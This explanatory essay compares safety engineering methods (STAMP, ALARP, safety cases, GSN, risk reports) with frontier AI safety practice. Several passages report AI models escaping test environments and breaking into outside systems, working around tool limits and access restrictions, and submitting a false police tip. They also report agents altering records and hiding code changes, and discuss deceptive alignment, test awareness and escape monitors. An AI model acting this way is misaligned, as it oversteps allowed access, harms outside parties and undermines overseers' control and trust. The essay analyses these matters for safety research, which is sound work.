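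The review shows that much published work would look familiar to an engineer. It is poor evidence of what frontier researchers worry about, because it stops in November 2023 and leaves out online forums and much of what AI companies publish. The word "robust" also brings in papers on noisy data whose authors may never have considered their work AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the gaps in coverage. A count of papers could not show that concern about existential risk is mistaken, and they say they do not mean to diminish that concern.

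### "Concrete Problems" in engineering terms

In 2016 Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, and several colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential list of technical problems that could lead to accidents. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, took three of the problems and compared each with real events:

| Problem | Real case | What went wrong |
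|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration (learning without doing harm on the way) | Uber and Tesla cars on public roads | Uber's managers could check on their test drivers but rarely did, and a Tesla driver relied too heavily on Autopilot |
| Avoiding negative side effects | The Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations | A lawsuit accused Netflix of exposing customers' private viewing records |
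| Scalable oversight (supervising a system when checking its work is costly) | IBM Watson's cancer adviser at a Texas hospital | Without access to patient records, it relied on guidelines and journals and adapted poorly to a new drug |

The Tesla case is the most relevant to loss of control. AI researchers study "safe interruptibility", which means building a system that people can always stop. The Tesla already had this property, since the driver could override Autopilot at any moment, but he died in Florida in 2016 when he did not override it before the car hit a truck. An engineer would therefore want both a working off switch and someone who is watching, understands that the system has gone wrong, and has enough time and authority to stop it.

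Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should look for mistakes in engineering practice as well as flaws in theory, and should check their ideas against real cases. But none of their cases involves a machine that could plan how to get around its operators. The cases show that an off switch can fail even with a passive system, and leave open what else might go wrong with a more capable one.

### Hazards without a defined use

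Engineers begin with a system and its intended use, so "AI might kill everyone" gives them little to analyse. Feakins and colleagues find the same vagueness in narrower claims. Accidentally training a model towards the wrong goal is a known hazard, for example, but they ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, or whether it requires a certain number of deaths or a superintelligent model that is scheming on purpose. They also ask who would decide.

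An engineer can analyse the hazards of a general-purpose model without a conventional statement of intended use, by defining the system by what the model has access to. A frontier developer can point out that such a statement is hard to write because the product is meant to be general. Customers use one model to write code, plan holidays and run laboratory software, and they find new uses every day.

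An AI company might use a model as a programmer, with permission to change the code that trains and monitors its successors. In STAMP's terms, one hazard would be that copies of the model are running and the staff cannot stop them. Analysts can then ask which actions might cause this, such as creating a new account or switching off a monitor, and who would notice, without having to predict every job that customers will give the model. The sceptics' demand for a defined system is therefore reasonable, and people who worry about loss of control can meet it for particular deployments.

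### Risks without a probability

Nobody has measured the probability of extinction. According to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), an interview with Russell, Amodei put the chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm to humanity at 25%, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put it at 10%. Both figures are personal judgements made without failure records.

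Safety engineers already deal with hazards to which they can't assign a usable probability, such as systematic failures in software. Kroll and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that failures are unlikely and then ignoring them. The lack of a good estimate is a reason to distrust Amodei's 25%, but it doesn't justify using zero.

Russell instead asks what probability people should accept. He takes one in ten million a year as acceptable for a nuclear meltdown. Because extinction is worse, he says its acceptable chance "has got to be one in 100 million [to] one in a billion". He concludes that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. That multiple implies a current risk of about 0.1% a year, which is roughly Pichai's 10% spread evenly over a century. Spreading the 10% over ten years would make the multiple ten times larger.

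Russell's limit is very strict by engineering standards. The lowest failure rate anyone can claim under IEC 61508 for a single safety system in constant use is about one in 100,000 a year, a thousand times higher than Russell's more lenient figure. Measured by expected deaths, however, the limit is generous. If a meltdown killed 4,000 people, extinction would kill two million times as many, so keeping expected deaths the same would require a limit of one in 20 trillion a year.

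No test could confirm that an AI system meets any of these limits. By the rule of three, it would take 300 million years without a catastrophe to support a claim of one in 100 million a year. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a question-and-answer session, reports Russell's account that AI companies say governments can't impose any requirement on risk because the companies don't know how to comply with one. Russell answers that nobody would accept this argument from the builders of nuclear power stations. He compares the companies to an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers and can't guarantee anything because it doesn't know how the birds work.

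As Bloomfield and Rushby argued about cars, confidence in such low rates has to come mainly from understanding the system. So Russell's limit would forbid any system that might plausibly cause extinction until its developers understood it far better than they do now. People who think present systems can't cause extinction would say these systems already meet the limit, so the two sides would still have to settle what the systems can do.

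### Evidence from accidents and near misses

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that today's safety methods cannot scale to superintelligence by pointing to commercial aviation, which became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. Early aircraft inspections developed over decades into today's strict airworthiness rules, and she expects AI standards to develop in a similar way. She also proposes a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation.

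This answer assumes that people survive each failure and can correct its causes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because nobody could learn from the error. Waiting for a smaller disaster is not much better. Russell told NDTV that the head of one AI company had said in private that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would be the best case, because it would make governments regulate.

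Engineers can learn from near misses, in which the early steps of an accident occur but the serious harm does not, before the first disaster. AI companies disclosed several possible examples in 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its model Claude had got into other organisations' systems.

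Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case. In all four, the test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test was misconfigured and connected to the real internet. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

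Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers milder behaviour. Claude:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool

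Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

One of the October cases had an ordinary cause. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. An engineer could have foreseen that a model with this task might send something to a real organisation, and could have blocked every "submit" button. Anthropic later took the broader step of cutting off web access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

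These incidents are good evidence that current models sometimes exceed their instructions and affect people outside a test, but they don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. Three break-ins in about 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, while nine incidents in 43 runs is about one in five. The two counts cover different behaviour, and the testers set up the runs differently. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the protections against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models.

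Reports from ordinary use have other weaknesses. Eastern Eye writes that an observatory has recorded more than 1,600 "loss-of-control incidents" in 2026. The observatory relies on posts on the social network X, mostly by software developers. In one recent incident, an AI agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class in Australia so that its user could have the place. Common Dreams quotes researchers who found hundreds of mostly low-stakes incidents and called them "precursor behaviors" of a loss of control emergency.

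That comparison is only partly convincing. When two airliners pass too close, investigators know what would have happened if they had been slightly closer. The gym agent did something its user had not asked for, but there is no sign that it would have resisted being switched off. The incident is therefore evidence about an early step in the loss of control scenario, but provides little evidence about the later steps that would make it a catastrophe.

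A fair comparison also needs consistent reporting. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's published model reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how its models behave. The catalogue's compilers warn that companies may have missed or kept quiet about much more severe incidents. Aviation regulators reduce this problem by making some reports compulsory, so an airline doesn't look worse merely because it is more open.

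### Organisations and goals

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Some people at NASA and its contractors had known about the danger, but the organisation had grown used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Kroll and colleagues use cases like this to argue that disasters come from rushed work, bad incentives and ignored warnings. They think asking about a model's goals draws attention away from the people who decided to build and deploy it.

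Anthropic's four break-ins partly support them. An outside partner built the faulty tests, nobody noticed the misconfiguration in time, and a break-in from January came to light only in August. But the model's behaviour also mattered, because the same misconfiguration would have been nearly harmless if the model had reliably stopped. Anthropic reports that Claude tried to stop the task in some cases. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked.

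Frontier researchers also point out that a capable system may act against its safeguards. OpenAI's models found a flaw in their test environment and used it to get out, whereas a stuck valve doesn't look for a way around the emergency shutdown. Engineers can calculate how often two barriers will both fail by chance, but that figure doesn't apply to a system that keeps trying until it finds a way through both.

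This makes the organisation's choices more important, since people still decide what access to give a model and how closely to watch it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A safety engineer would recognise this as a guard, but would also notice that a classifier is normally a learned component, so its developers need evidence that it doesn't miss the same attempts that other monitors miss.

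### Whether a deceptive model is a fault, an insufficiency or an adversary

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as an AI system's covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A common worry is "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves as its developers want during training and testing but would act differently once it had the opportunity.

Existing engineering categories each cover part of this. It resembles a systematic failure, because a mistake in training has built the problem into every copy. It also resembles a functional insufficiency, because the hardware and software run exactly as designed and the shortfall is in what the developers trained the model to do. And it resembles an attack, because the model works to defeat the checks on it. Each category suggests a different remedy:

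| Category | Usual remedy | Difficulty with a deceptive model |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic failure | Find the mistake, correct it and test again | The model may pass the new test because it recognises it as a test |
| Functional insufficiency | Search more scenarios for triggering conditions | The triggering condition may be that nobody is testing the model |
| Adversary | Limit its access and assume it will look for weak points | The developer has to distrust its own product, which may be too restricted to be useful |

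Habli's test for a security event requires malicious intent, which is hard to establish in a model. Engineers can find out whether a system behaves differently under test without settling that question. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The software had no intentions, although the people who wrote it did. Repeating the official test would not have exposed it, and researchers found the problem by measuring emissions on the road.

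In practice, engineers need to ask whether a component behaves differently when someone tests it. If it might, they should design the safeguards as they would against an adversary, but treat the cause as an insufficiency that better training might remove. Security and safety teams then have separate jobs and don't have to argue over whose problem it is.

Feakins and colleagues classify both deceptive alignment and a model's ability to help with weapons as hazardous events. Under Guide 51, deceptive alignment seems closer to a hazard, because it is a lasting feature of the model, as the moving ram is of the press. The hazardous event would be something the model does, such as switching off a monitor. Engineers can address the two separately, by trying to train a model that doesn't deceive and by arranging the system so that a deceptive model has no opportunity to do damage.

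The available figures mostly concern training. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, which reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1% in tests. Feakins and colleagues treat this as a risk reduction in the engineering sense. A tenfold reduction would be about the minimum that IEC 61508 requires of a SIL 1 safety function. But unlike the valve in a resin plant, a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, so part of the improvement might come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

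The evidence that models deceive in practice is mixed. In the four break-ins, Claude never tried to hide what it had done and never abandoned the exercise it was given. But in other case studies, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Its researchers present these as concrete examples of otherwise abstract threats. Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that tests for scheming may produce behaviour that doesn't occur in real use, so they collect incidents from outside the laboratory.

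### ALARP when severity has no ceiling

Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite", and so would the risk. They suggest that the problem is eased by the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule, which lets whoever is responsible for a risk accept what remains once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

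But ALARP doesn't work if severity is infinite. If extinction is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability has infinite value, so no safety measure is too expensive. The company would have to keep adding measures forever and could never release the model. It also couldn't choose between two measures, because both would have infinite value.

Assigning extinction a finite severity gives a usable limit on spending. Suppose society is willing to spend £2 million to prevent one expected death, and regards a cost as grossly disproportionate once it exceeds ten times the gain. With eight billion people alive, a measure that cuts the annual chance of extinction by one in a billion would prevent eight expected deaths a year, so the company should pay up to £160 million a year for it. For a cut of one in a million, the limit would be £160 billion a year. These sums count only people now alive,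 and including future generations would make them much larger.

The method breaks down in practice because nobody can say whether a new monitoring system cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million or one in a billion, and the justified budget differs a thousandfold between the two. British engineers rarely need such calculations for familiar hazards because they can usually show that they have followed established good practice, but little such practice exists for frontier AI.

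ALARP also applies only to tolerable risks. HSE's general guidance puts the limit for members of the public at about a one in 10,000 chance of death a year, and above that a company normally can't justify a risk by the cost of reducing it. Since extinction kills everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. The 0.1% a year implied by Russell's comparison would therefore be ten times the limit. An engineer can reach this conclusion without assigning a value to humanity's survival, but she still has to justify the 0.1% estimate.

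A limit on individual risk is too weak by itself because it treats a one in 10,000 chance of killing one person the same as a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. Regulators of dangerous industries therefore set stricter limits for accidents that could kill many people at once, and Russell's figure follows the same reasoning.

Feakins and colleagues give the decision to accept the remaining risk to the "risk owner", who for a frontier model would normally be its developer. The developer gains from releasing the model, while the people at risk include billions who will never use it. Habli's earlier principle was that people at risk, or representatives they trust, should take part in such decisions. For a risk to everyone, those representatives would have to be governments, and Russell has asked them to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

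## Safety cases for frontier AI

A company that accepts a risk on other people's behalf owes them an explanation. In British industry, this explanation is usually a safety case, which the company writes and someone else, often a regulator, reviews.

### From nuclear power to other industries

Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, companies had traditionally shown that an installation was safe by following specific design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach. A company could follow every rule without thinking hard about how its own plant might cause a fatal accident.

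In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea exploded, killing 167 people, and regulations in 1992 required operators of offshore installations to write safety cases. The regulator assumes that an installation is unsafe until the operator convincingly argues that it is safe. Safety cases have since spread to railways, hospitals, driverless cars and high-rise buildings, and the Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it buys.

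Safety cases are popular, but there is limited evidence that they work. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases are an effective tool for regulators. Buhl et al. accept that the evidence is thin, but report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective.

### Goal Structuring Notation

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and gaps in its reasoning are easy to miss in prose. Many engineers therefore draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly set out in a 1999 thesis at York. Its main elements are:

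| Element | Shape | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim that the argument has to establish |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The way in which lower goals support a higher one |
| Context | Rounded box | The conditions and definitions that apply |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence, such as a test report |

A small argument about the press from the metal workshop, now fitted with a light beam that stops the ram, might look like this:

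- Goal 1: The ram crushes hands no more often than the tolerable rate
  - Context: One trained operator feeds in flat steel blanks by hand
  - Strategy: Deal separately with each way the beam could fail to protect a hand
    - Goal 2: The ram stops before a hand that breaks the beam can reach it
      - Solution: Measurements of stopping time and distance
    - Goal 3: The beam and its controller work when a hand breaks the beam
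      - Solution: Failure records and the test schedule
    - Goal 4: Nobody can reach the ram without breaking the beam
      - Solution: Inspection report on the side guards

Suppose the ram stops 0.15 seconds after a hand breaks the beam. A hand moving at 2 metres a second travels 30 centimetres in that time, so the measurements support Goal 2 if the beam is 40 centimetres from the ram.

A reviewer should also ask whether the three lower goals are enough to establish Goal 1. They are not, because a fitter may switch the beam off to clear a jam. The diagram makes the list of goals easy to check, but a reviewer who has never seen anyone clear a jam could still miss the omission. The diagram also helps show which evidence a design change affects. If the owner replaces the beam with a camera and a neural network, the failure records no longer support Goal 3, so the owner has to find other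 evidence.

Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 indicating that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. A rival notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence uses a separate box for the argument that connects evidence to a claim.

### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes him calling the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year flying record was safe, so they treated the safety case as a formality.

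The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the inquiry's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. These included hazard H73, a catastrophic fire around a duct. A careful reader of the hazard log could therefore have seen that the analysis was unfinished and questioned the conclusion that the aircraft was safe.

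In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the military's system had created a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He complained of long documents in obscure language, routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operated the equipment, and audits that checked only whether staff had followed the process. His inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to make people look for dangers.

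### Four arguments about a robber

Frontier AI researchers took up the safety case in 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed that developers use one to show that their AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths. They describe four kinds of argument and illustrate them with reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond:

| Argument | Claim about the AI | The robber |
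|---|---|---|
| Inability | It could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | He is an infant |
| Control | It could not do so under the restrictions in place | He is in jail |
| Trustworthiness | It could, but it will not | He does not steal |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe | The head of the security firm vouches for the diamond |

The developer first describes the whole system, including the people and software around the model. It then lists the outcomes it has to rule out and justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model. Next it divides the system into parts and argues that no part alone is likely to cause one of those outcomes. Finally, it argues that the parts are also unlikely to cause one by acting together, which Leveson would consider the most important step.

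To make an inability argument, testers first list ways the model could help cause a catastrophe. They then devise safe "proxy tasks" that any model able to help in those ways should also be able to do. The developer trains the model on examples of these tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal. If the model still fails the tasks, and the testers are about as inventive as real attackers, the developer has some grounds for saying the model is too weak to be dangerous.

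Clymer and colleagues rated this kind of argument practical and potentially strong, but expected it to stop working as models improved. That has largely happened for hacking. After OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in 2026, no leading developer could easily argue that its best models were too weak to break into computers. So developers have to rely more on arguments from control and trustworthiness. In a control argument, they assume that some models and users are doing all they can to cause a catastrophe, and show that the restrictions would stop them. Trustworthiness is harder to establish because a model may misbehave in situations too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. Clymer and colleagues thought that strong arguments for trustworthiness would probably need fundamental research advances.

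### From company policies to safety cases

Most large AI companies have a safety framework, a policy that sets out how they will test models and what they will do if they find dangerous abilities. Buhl and colleagues explain that a framework applies to the whole company, while a safety case applies to one system. To complete a safety case, a developer has to show that it followed its framework and also justify the framework itself, for example by explaining why a model below its threshold for dangerous abilities is safe enough to release.

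One illustrative safety case covers an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. The developer claims that the model has less than a one in ten million chance a year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people, a claim that no test could confirm directly. It argues that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event, and cites its own test results, reports from outside testers and experts' advice on which abilities would be dangerous. The case includes an allowance for improvements after release, such as a year's progress in prompts and supporting software. If improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

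Buhl and colleagues also compare safety cases with fixed rules as a way to regulate AI. A regulator can check compliance with a rule more cheaply and consistently, and outsiders can see what the rule requires. But nobody yet knows which rules would make a frontier model safe, and rules are slow to change. A safety case lets the company choose its methods, but it relies more on the regulator's judgement and may leave more room for favouritism. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases probably suit frontier AI, because the technology changes quickly and only a few well-funded companies develop it.

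The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have helped to write templates for several kinds of argument, including one that a model cannot help much with hacking and another that restrictions would contain an untrustworthy model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer would train the agent through debates in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. It would then argue that:

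- the agent has become good at debating
- an agent that is good at debating is mostly honest
- the agent will stay honest while in use
- the company can tolerate its occasional errors

Each step is open to question, and the institute's researchers say the argument would become convincing only if several research problems were solved.

### The argument comes too late

Feakins and colleagues argue that this literature uses the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Clymer, Buhl and their co-authors support their proposals by pointing to the use of safety cases in other industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this precedent supports the proposals only if AI developers also adopt those industries' techniques.

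Feakins and colleagues' most important complaint is about timing. In engineering, a safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is scrapped. Clymer and colleagues focus on decisions to deploy a model and on the "deployment window" in which people use it. Feakins and colleagues use aircraft engines as a comparison. Engineers need more evidence that an engine is safe than the absence of crashes in test aircraft. They also rely on decisions made throughout its design that reduced the chance of harm, and bird-strike tests are one step in a longer argument. For a model, such decisions include what to leave out of the training data and whether to use a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to follow.

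This criticism is fairer to some authors than to others. Clymer and colleagues mention only briefly that their framework could apply to training. However, they count use inside the company as deployment and want auditors to keep checking the safety case and withdraw approval if it no longer holds. Buhl and colleagues say that developers can use a safety case throughout a system's life to decide which safeguards it needs. Later work from the UK institute also covers development. Feakins and colleagues find the coverage limited and object to separate documents such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the others.

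Frontier researchers also have a good reason to concentrate on finished models. A developer that removes papers about viruses from the training data cannot calculate what the model will still be able to work out, so it has to test the model afterwards. Evidence from the design stage is therefore weaker for a model than for an engine, whose designer can calculate how strong a blade must be to survive a bird strike. Design-stage evidence is still valuable, because a developer that first considers the hazard after training has missed the chance to filter the data.

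Feakins and colleagues are more persuasive about organisations. They think the institute's researchers imply that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems, and they reply that careful organisations matter even more for more capable ones. Anthropic's misconfigured tests in 2026 support this reply.

### Evidence without an argument

The top-level claim in the institute's hacking template is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". One of the two claims supporting it is that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Feakins and colleagues object that the template links this supporting claim directly to evidence, although in its notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence, an argument should connect them.

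Suppose the evidence is that a model failed 50 hacking exercises. Someone still has to explain why a model that fails those exercises could not invent a new attack. An author who writes down the explanation will probably notice how weak it is, and may then run harder exercises or make a more modest claim.

Other frontier AI researchers had already begun to address this weakness. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method to the same template. They checked whether each conclusion followed from the claims below it and listed reasons the argument might be wrong, called "defeaters". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types that developers can reuse. Such a catalogue makes it harder to leave out the argument by accident,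 but developers can still write a bad one.

### The dispute over risk cases

Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators read a "risk case" alongside each safety case. Independent experts would write it to show how the system could cause a catastrophe, and the two sides would argue in front of the evaluators. They cite Haddon-Cave, as well as Leveson's warning that safety arguments often omit dangers and that evaluators may not notice the omissions.

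Feakins and colleagues point out that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that the *International AI Safety Report* has since repeated the recommendation. They are right about the history, and Clymer and colleagues should have mentioned it. But Haddon-Cave wanted a new name and better practice for the document the military already produced, while Clymer and colleagues want a second document by different authors. The ministry's decision is therefore weak evidence against their proposal.

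The idea also has support within safety engineering. Assurance 2.0 requires a search for defeaters, and Barrett and colleagues recommend involving people from outside the company because developers have blind spots about their own systems. An independent critic might well have asked why so many of the Nimrod's hazards, including the fire hazard H73, were still open or unclassified.

Feakins and colleagues also object to the suggestion that regulators turn parts of a safety case into "hard standards", arguing that safety cases exist to avoid rigid rules. Clymer and colleagues give the example of requiring a company to protect a model from theft once the model can survive and copy itself on the internet. A safety case explains why such a rule is useful, and the rule is easier to enforce than the whole argument. Established industries also combine safety cases with rigid rules, so this criticism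 seems weaker than the one about timing.

### A worked argument on weapons and deception

To show what they want, Feakins and colleagues drew an argument in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context, such as public release or use in a transport network. The strategy is to deal with each hazardous event on a list. They develop two, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deceptive alignment, and divide the controls for each by stage. The evidence is roughly as follows, with X for figures that a developer would have to supply:

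| Stage | Help with weapons | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Filtering the training data reduced harmful output by X%, and later training reduced it by X% | Training made the model's stated reasoning X% more faithful to how it reaches answers, and it showed awareness of being tested in under X% of examples |
| Deployment | Testers needed over X hours to get past the model's written rules, and only identified organisations may retrain the model | Training the model to reason about its safety rules reduced the risk by X% |
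| After deployment | Monitoring identifies harmful output at a rate of X% | Monitoring detects unfaithful reasoning with X% accuracy |

The layout improves on a list of test results because an assessor can see at once whether a developer relies entirely on tests of the finished model and which goals have no evidence. Feakins and colleagues also include a separate claim about whether the list of hazardous events is complete, which an assessor would question.

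The evidence would probably not satisfy an assessor even with real numbers. The goals are that each risk is "sufficiently controlled", but nobody has decided how low the risk must be. Suppose training cuts harmful answers by 99%, from one in ten requests to one in 1,000. Someone who tries 1,000 varied requests can still expect to get one harmful answer.

The time testers need to get past the rules is also hard to interpret. If they need 3,000 hours on average, 10,000 people who each try for an hour put in more than three times that effort, and one of them may succeed and publish the method. The assessor would therefore need to know how many people are likely to try and how quickly the company could respond.

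The evidence about deception is weaker still. A low rate of test awareness may mean only that researchers failed to detect it. The works that Feakins and colleagues cite for more faithful reasoning include the institute's sketch about debate, which describes what researchers would need to show but reports no such result. At the deployment stage, the goal is for another model to limit deception through monitoring, but the evidence appears to come from a training method that uses no such monitor.

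The diagram also lacks an argument that the controls are sufficient together. A developer cannot simply multiply the reductions, because one clever request might get past the model's training, its written rules and the monitor. The diagram therefore partly shares the fault that its authors found in the hacking template. They present it as a basic case study to develop in later work, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished safety case. An assessor could reasonably accept the structure but return most of the evidence for more work.

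### Safety cases or risk reports

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that AI companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases, because asking researchers to explain why a model is safe encourages them to overlook evidence that it is not. This pressure is worse if the company would release the model anyway, since the researchers then have to make it look as good as possible. The same thing happened with the Nimrod, whose assessors started from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe and worked backwards.

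Greenblatt wants companies to publish risk reports that collect all the important evidence for and against danger. The reports would cover misbehaviour by models, security failures, broken commitments and employees' views, as well as risks the company lacks the evidence to rule out. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review the reports and comment on anything the company removed before publication. The reports would not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk.

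Greenblatt also considers the main objection to his proposal. When evidence is scarce, a company that must argue for safety and fails has a reason to stop, but a company that merely reports finding no strong evidence of danger can carry on. Companies could also avoid looking for such evidence. Greenblatt agrees that developers should have the burden of proof, but he expects them to respond by writing bad safety cases and doubts that a bad safety case would be enough to make anyone act.

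In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Clymer describes the opposite effect on researchers. He expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking, and says that working on them improved his understanding of how to reduce AI risks. Both effects are plausible, because writing down every step may help a researcher find a gap, but the researcher has a reason not to mention it if their employer has already announced a release date.

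Feakins and colleagues answer Greenblatt by saying that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, which is much of what he wants. This is true of good safety cases, but an established defence company wrote the Nimrod safety case within a mature engineering tradition, so adopting that tradition would not protect AI companies from paper safety. An independent critic and a regulator able to refuse permission would help more.

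The practical disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because both proposals give the reader the company's argument together with the best reasons to doubt it. Greenblatt would let companies include a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers could criticise it. Clymer and colleagues would have evaluators read a safety case alongside an independent account of the dangers.

Companies have moved partly in Greenblatt's direction in their own documents. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their frameworks, and in 2024 Anthropic published sketches of possible safety cases for more dangerous models. Developers routinely publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and protections but usually leave readers to work out the overall argument. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports under the third version of its framework.

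According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on LessWrong, the first one is 104 pages long and deals with catastrophic risks one by one. It contributes to decisions about releasing models but does not automatically block a release. The commentary criticizes the omission of some risks and proposes a "Risks Not Considered" section that gives the reason for each omission. A safety engineer would ask for the same thing, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the company judged a hazard to be minor or never thought of it.

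### How much confidence a case deserves

A safety case usually ends with a yes-or-no claim, such as that a system poses no unacceptable risk. Whoever decides whether to release the system also needs to know how likely the claim is to be true. Barrett and colleagues compare this with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 19 times out of 20, so that confidence in the forecast is 95%.

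They tried to calculate such a figure for a small part of the hacking template, with seven components that all had to be true. If the components are independent and each has a probability c of being true, the confidence in the whole is c⁷. With 95% confidence in each component, the result is only about 70%. To reach 95% overall:

c⁷ = 0.95, so c ≈ 0.993

Each component therefore needs 99.3% confidence. A second method adds up the doubts, which gives a safe lower limit on overall confidence even if the components are not independent. Seven doubts of 0.7% come to about 5%, so this method leads to the same requirement. An argument with 100 such components would need about 99.95% confidence in each.

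Barrett and colleagues expect such figures to be very hard to justify, particularly for judgements about the future. Supporting the same claim with two independent arguments could help. If each has an 80% chance of being sound, there is only a 4% chance that both are unsound. However, two arguments that rely on the same tests may fail together, like the alarm and the shutdown that share a thermometer.

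Even 95% confidence in a safety case may be far too low when the risk is catastrophic. Suppose a developer argues, as in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, that its model has a one in ten million chance a year of causing a disaster, and is 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, suppose the true chance is one in 1,000. The 5% doubt then adds a risk of one in 20,000 a year, which is 500 times the claimed risk. Nearly all the danger comes from the possibility that the safety case is wrong, so the developer would gain more from looking for mistakes in it than from lowering the risk figure in its top claim.

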